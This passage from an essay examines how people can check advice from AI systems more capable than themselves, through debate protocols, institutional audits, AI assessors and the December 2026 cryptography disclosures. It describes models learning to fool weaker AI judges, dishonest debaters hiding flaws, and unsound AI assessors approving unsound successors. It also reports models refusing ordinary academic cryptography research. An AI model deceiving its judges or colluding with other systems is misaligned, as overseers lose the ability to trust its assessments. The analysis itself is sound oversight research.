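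In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. Judges got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, accepting 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and about as many right ones. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement added almost no benefit.

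These judges were machines, but people can use the same method. They can ask a second system for the most serious error in the first system's answer, then check that point. This takes less work than checking the whole answer, and unlike a vote, it doesn't require them to trust either system. The method won't help if the second system misses the same error, or if people can't check the objection.

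Using debate in training creates another problem, because a system rewarded for winning may learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies with conflicting results. In one, training through debate made models less likely to earn rewards by cheating. In the other, models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to fool the weaker AI judge.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

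The debate about prime numbers works only if Bob can tell which half Alice got wrong. A dishonest debater can escape detection by choosing an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and takes an example from 2020 work by Beth Barnes.

Some numbers, such as the product of two very large primes, are too hard to factor, but quick tests can still show that they aren't prime. Alice might claim that one of these numbers is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. Whichever range he challenges, she divides it again, and he will almost certainly end up disputing a small range that she is right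 about. Alice can argue this way without knowing where the flaw is herself.

Bob could show the judge a quick test here, but few real disputes have one. A critic might be sure that a 500-page case for building a dam contains a serious mistake, yet be unable to locate it. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found a specific flaw, a dishonest advisor can win by making his case complicated enough, but rejecting them all would mean rejecting many long arguments that are correct. Debaters in Barnes's experiments came up with such complicated, flawed arguments themselves.

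One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, as the protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) in effect require. But this gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that the judge had to look at only one small part of the argument.

The 2025 proposal gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the faulty one. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a claim a person can judge. Alice is rewarded for correctly identifying Bob's errors, with a larger reward for larger errors.

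Suppose Alice divides a false argument into four parts, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is wrong and gives each a 25% chance of being the one. Alice has no good way to show that he has misjudged any particular part. If she divides each part into four again, each of the 16 smaller parts has about a 6% chance of being wrong, and after five rounds the chance is about 1 in 1,000. She can gain very little from errors that small, so Bob, who has said from the start that her argument fails, can win without ever finding the flaw.

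The proof that honesty wins depends on several assumptions. An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that her argument raises. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that slight doubts about its parts don't add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, most will still show this after a few are found to be flawed. But a chain of 1,000 steps fails if any one step does, so a doubt of 1 in 1,000 about each step could add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. An honest Alice may therefore lose with a correct argument of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the procedure can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones, and they would rather reject a true claim than accept a false one.

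Bob must also be able to do somewhat more computation than Alice. In the proof, the amount he needs grows so quickly with the number of parts that Alice can use only a few at each step. The guarantee applies on average across many questions, so it doesn't rule out a rare but important lie. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the first version of the proof.

The procedure also assumes that the human's final judgement is right. That is reasonable if the last question is whether a line of code does what Alice says. But in a dispute about whether the dam is worth the villages it would flood, the last question may be how to weigh people's homes against cheaper electricity, and the judge may get that wrong even if the debaters do their jobs well.

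## Checks made by institutions

Even a well-designed debate needs a capable judge, and few people have time to judge one every time they take advice. They mostly leave such work to institutions. Specialists have usually assessed a new medicine or bridge before the public uses it.

### Claims that everyone repeats

Individual vigilance works best face to face. If two friends give you different accounts of the same party, you will probably notice and wonder who is right. Sperber and colleagues suspect that people are less alert to claims they hear from everyone around them. Suppose Andy tells Barbara that champagne is expensive. He is mainly vouching for it as something that people in their circle accept, so if she disagrees, she has to disagree with all of them.

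Like a reputation, a widely held claim may have come from a single source or changed as it spread. These problems can be obvious among a few friends, but nobody sees the whole route a claim takes across a country. Sperber and colleagues therefore call vigilance on this scale "short-sighted". A chatbot that gave millions of people the same wrong answer could make this worse, because someone who heard it from five friends might count five sources instead of one.

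Institutions can do some of the checking that individuals can't. Courts have rules for examining evidence and questioning witnesses, scientific journals ask specialists to review papers, and licensing boards assess people. Checks on sources and checks on content affect each other, sometimes for the worse. For example, reviewers who should judge only the paper are often swayed by the author's reputation. Some institutions exist to protect an established authority or impose a dogma, and Sperber and colleagues don't count these as epistemic vigilance.

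### How a licence works

A patient who can't tell a good surgeon from a bad one can still find out whether she has a licence. It stands for a chain of judgements:

1. The patient trusts the licence because a medical board issued it.
2. The board trusted examiners who had tested the surgeon's knowledge and skill.
3. The examiners got their posts because more experienced surgeons had assessed them.

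Sperber and colleagues write that professionals have proved themselves to "experts who are even more qualified". Everyone in this chain judges someone they are equipped to judge, and a patient only has to recognise a genuine licence.

The country's best surgeons have no one more expert to assess them, so they assess one another. They can do this because they follow each other's reasoning and can see whether patients recover. If an AI system planned operations better than any of them, they might be unable to follow its reasoning, which would leave no one to check that reasoning. They could still see whether patients recovered.

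An assessor doesn't always need to be more skilled than whoever is being assessed. A driving examiner can fail a racing driver who runs a red light. The lack of more skilled assessors matters most where judging the work takes as much skill as doing it, and where nobody can wait to see how the work turns out.

### Tests and audits

Institutions can test an AI system far smarter than their staff by asking it questions whose answers they already know. Some answers come from later events. For example, old medical records show which patients turned out to have cancer. Testers can also create a known answer by planting a fault. If they take a sound bridge design, make one beam too thin and ask the system whether the bridge is safe, they know the right answer even if they could never have spotted the fault themselves. But they can only plant faults that people have thought of.

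Institutions can test systems on a scale that individuals can't. A regulator could put thousands of secret questions to a system in a day, while a user checking a few answers at a time would need months.

Outside auditors don't need special insight into a system's advice to find out whether the company ran the tests it reported, left out bad results, or sold a different version from the one it tested. An accountant can likewise discover that money is missing from a bank without being a better banker than its managers. Such audits make a track record more believable, but they can't supply one for questions whose answers nobody knows. Who pays the auditors also matters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, while collecting fees from the firms that issued them.

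### AI systems as assessors

Other AI systems may be able to assess the most capable systems if no person can. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for research on AI safety, a field that often has no answer key.

Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

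The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Nineteen models took the test, and the best of 19 people tossing coins would reach 60% about half the time. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests that it wasn't only lucky. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

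The human standard is also unreliable. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about which proposal was better only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model couldn't search the web, so neither had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

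Even with more time, the test would only measure agreement with experts. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal 87% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two of them would then agree about 77% of the time. A perfect judge would match the answer key only 87% of the time, while a system that copied the researchers' mistakes could score 100%. Such a test can show that a system judges about as well as the experts, but a system that judged better would lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

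People can catch some bad assessors without knowing the right answers. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, some models changed the probability they gave to each by up to 25 percentage points. The models most sensitive to order also tended to score worst. An institution could reject such models before using them on anything important.

Suppose that future systems become good enough to assess their successors, that half of all candidate systems give sound advice, and that people pick a first generation of assessors that are all sound. Those systems assess a more capable generation, the ones they approve assess the next, and so on. A sound assessor approves 90% of sound candidates and 10% of unsound ones. The table shows the results if unsound assessors guess, and if they favour unsound candidates, approving 90% of them and 10% of sound ones.

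| Generation | Share sound if unsound assessors guess | Share sound if they favour unsound candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 90% | 90% |
| Third | 86% | 82% |
| Fourth | 84% | 76% |
| Eventually | 83% | 50% |

The chain works however far it extends above human ability if unsound assessors only guess. But if they favour other unsound candidates, approved candidates will eventually be sound only half the time, the same as before assessment. This can happen without conspiracy, because models share many mistakes and a system will tend to approve an answer that contains a mistake it would have made itself. People could check for this bias by regularly slipping in candidates they had deliberately made faulty.

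### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case shows how people rely on institutions when they can't inspect a claim at all. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

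Most people couldn't have judged the mathematics anyway, but independent specialists could have judged it for them. Specialists had that chance in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES attack was harder to check, since even a computer-checked proof often needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

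In December, outsiders had to rely on statements from people who had seen the evidence. On December 2, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

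This gives an outsider good reason to believe the weaknesses are real. The agencies employ cryptographers who can judge such work, and would be embarrassed if the findings proved wrong. The companies are also acting as if they believe the findings, and have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The number of confirmations is less clear. Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so an outsider can't tell whether British specialists checked the mathematics themselves. The companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the companies coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. Agreement among organisations that coordinate their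 statements may be little better as evidence than a statement from one of them. The two companies' separate discoveries are better evidence, though the companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

The assurance that there is no immediate threat needs separate scrutiny, because officials might give it to prevent panic even if it were false. If you think there is a 20% chance of an immediate threat, and that officials would admit it half the time, their denial should lower your estimate to 11%. If you think they would never admit it, your estimate should stay at 20%. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The two messages are compatible, since military secrets may have to stay secret for decades, but outsiders can't work out from them how serious the weaknesses are, and businesses can't tell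 which of their systems to replace first.

The companies might be able to prove more without revealing their methods. If an attack is fast enough to carry out, an independent cryptographer could create a pair of keys, publish one and challenge the company to find the other. Finding it would be convincing evidence, but would also reveal to criminals which algorithm to attack. For a slower attack, the company would need something like a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a valid proof without revealing it. In a simple version, the checker sets 20 random challenges. If a company without a valid proof has a 50% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 20 is about one in a million.

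Google published a zero-knowledge proof in March 2026, according to Bischoff in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*. The proof was meant to show that Google had a method for breaking a common form of encryption on a quantum computer with at most a twentieth of the qubits, or units of quantum information, that experts had thought necessary. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon found that Google's proof could also "prove" false claims, such as that a computer could break the encryption without performing any logical operations. Google and its collaborators corrected the flaw in April. The episode is a warning about new kinds of proof, but it also shows the value of letting outsiders examine them, since Ryan's team could find the flaw only because Google had published the proof.

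Independent experts could also examine the December findings in confidence. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on November 29 that cryptographers had already formed a group to assess claimed advances. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that the civilian standards agency, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it can gain from weaknesses that remain secret. Confirmation from experts with different interests would be more informative to the public than another statement from an intelligence agency. If the details come out, people can check what the agencies told them in December and decide how far to believe them next time.

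### Google DeepMind's proposals

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose rules for a world in which AI systems produce and organise much of what people know. They expect these systems to act as scientists, journalists, teachers and archivists, choosing what to investigate without constant human direction. They warn that human critical review of such systems could become obsolete.

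Under proposals written for Google DeepMind, a trustworthy system would have to demonstrate competence, be open to falsification, show epistemic virtues, and serve people's own goals for knowledge and understanding. Society would also need technical systems for tracing where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience.

Falsification can work even when a system is far more competent than the people checking it. If a system predicts that an alloy will crack below −40°C, engineers can test the prediction even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. Asking for testable predictions helps less with a forecast for 2080 or a judgement about which of two policies is fairer. Virtues such as admitting uncertainty are useful in an honest system, but a dishonest one could imitate them. Tracing claims to their origin would help people notice when five reports came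 from a single chatbot, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot was right.

Marchal and colleagues say the three properties of a trustworthy system can be verified, but given their warning about human review, it is unclear who would verify them. Competence on questions with known answers is the easiest to check. Google also sells AI systems, so its customers have reason to want someone else to do the checking.

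### Depending on the systems under assessment

Institutions that use AI to keep up with AI may lose the ability to judge it independently. The UK's AI Security Institute expects that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable systems on high-stakes tasks, and is particularly concerned about systems that carry out AI research. If a regulator's staff use an AI system to read safety reports, they may gradually stop being able to read them unaided. They would then struggle to notice when the system missed something, especially if its supplier had also built the AI under review.

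Dependence on a system can also make its licence impossible to revoke in practice, even if the regulator still has the legal power to do so. Suppose hospitals dismiss most of their radiologists because an approved system reads scans better. If the regulator later discovers a serious fault, withdrawing approval might harm more patients than leaving the system in use.

Cryptographers may already face a version of this problem. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, cites a Financial Times report that the NSA asked AI companies to pause their cryptographic research, except for work by small teams cooperating with the agency. He has also heard from colleagues that leading models now refuse to help with ordinary academic research that they would have helped with weeks earlier. The companies have a serious reason for such restrictions, because the same help could let criminals develop attacks.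 But independent experts who have lost access to the best tools will find it harder to check what the companies and the government tell the public.

Institutions can limit their dependence on AI if they start early. A regulator could have its staff assess a random sample of cases without AI, buy its tools from companies it doesn't regulate, and require hospitals to keep enough radiologists to manage if it suspends a system. All of this costs money and will look more wasteful as the systems improve. Staff working without AI will still miss faults that people can no longer recognise.
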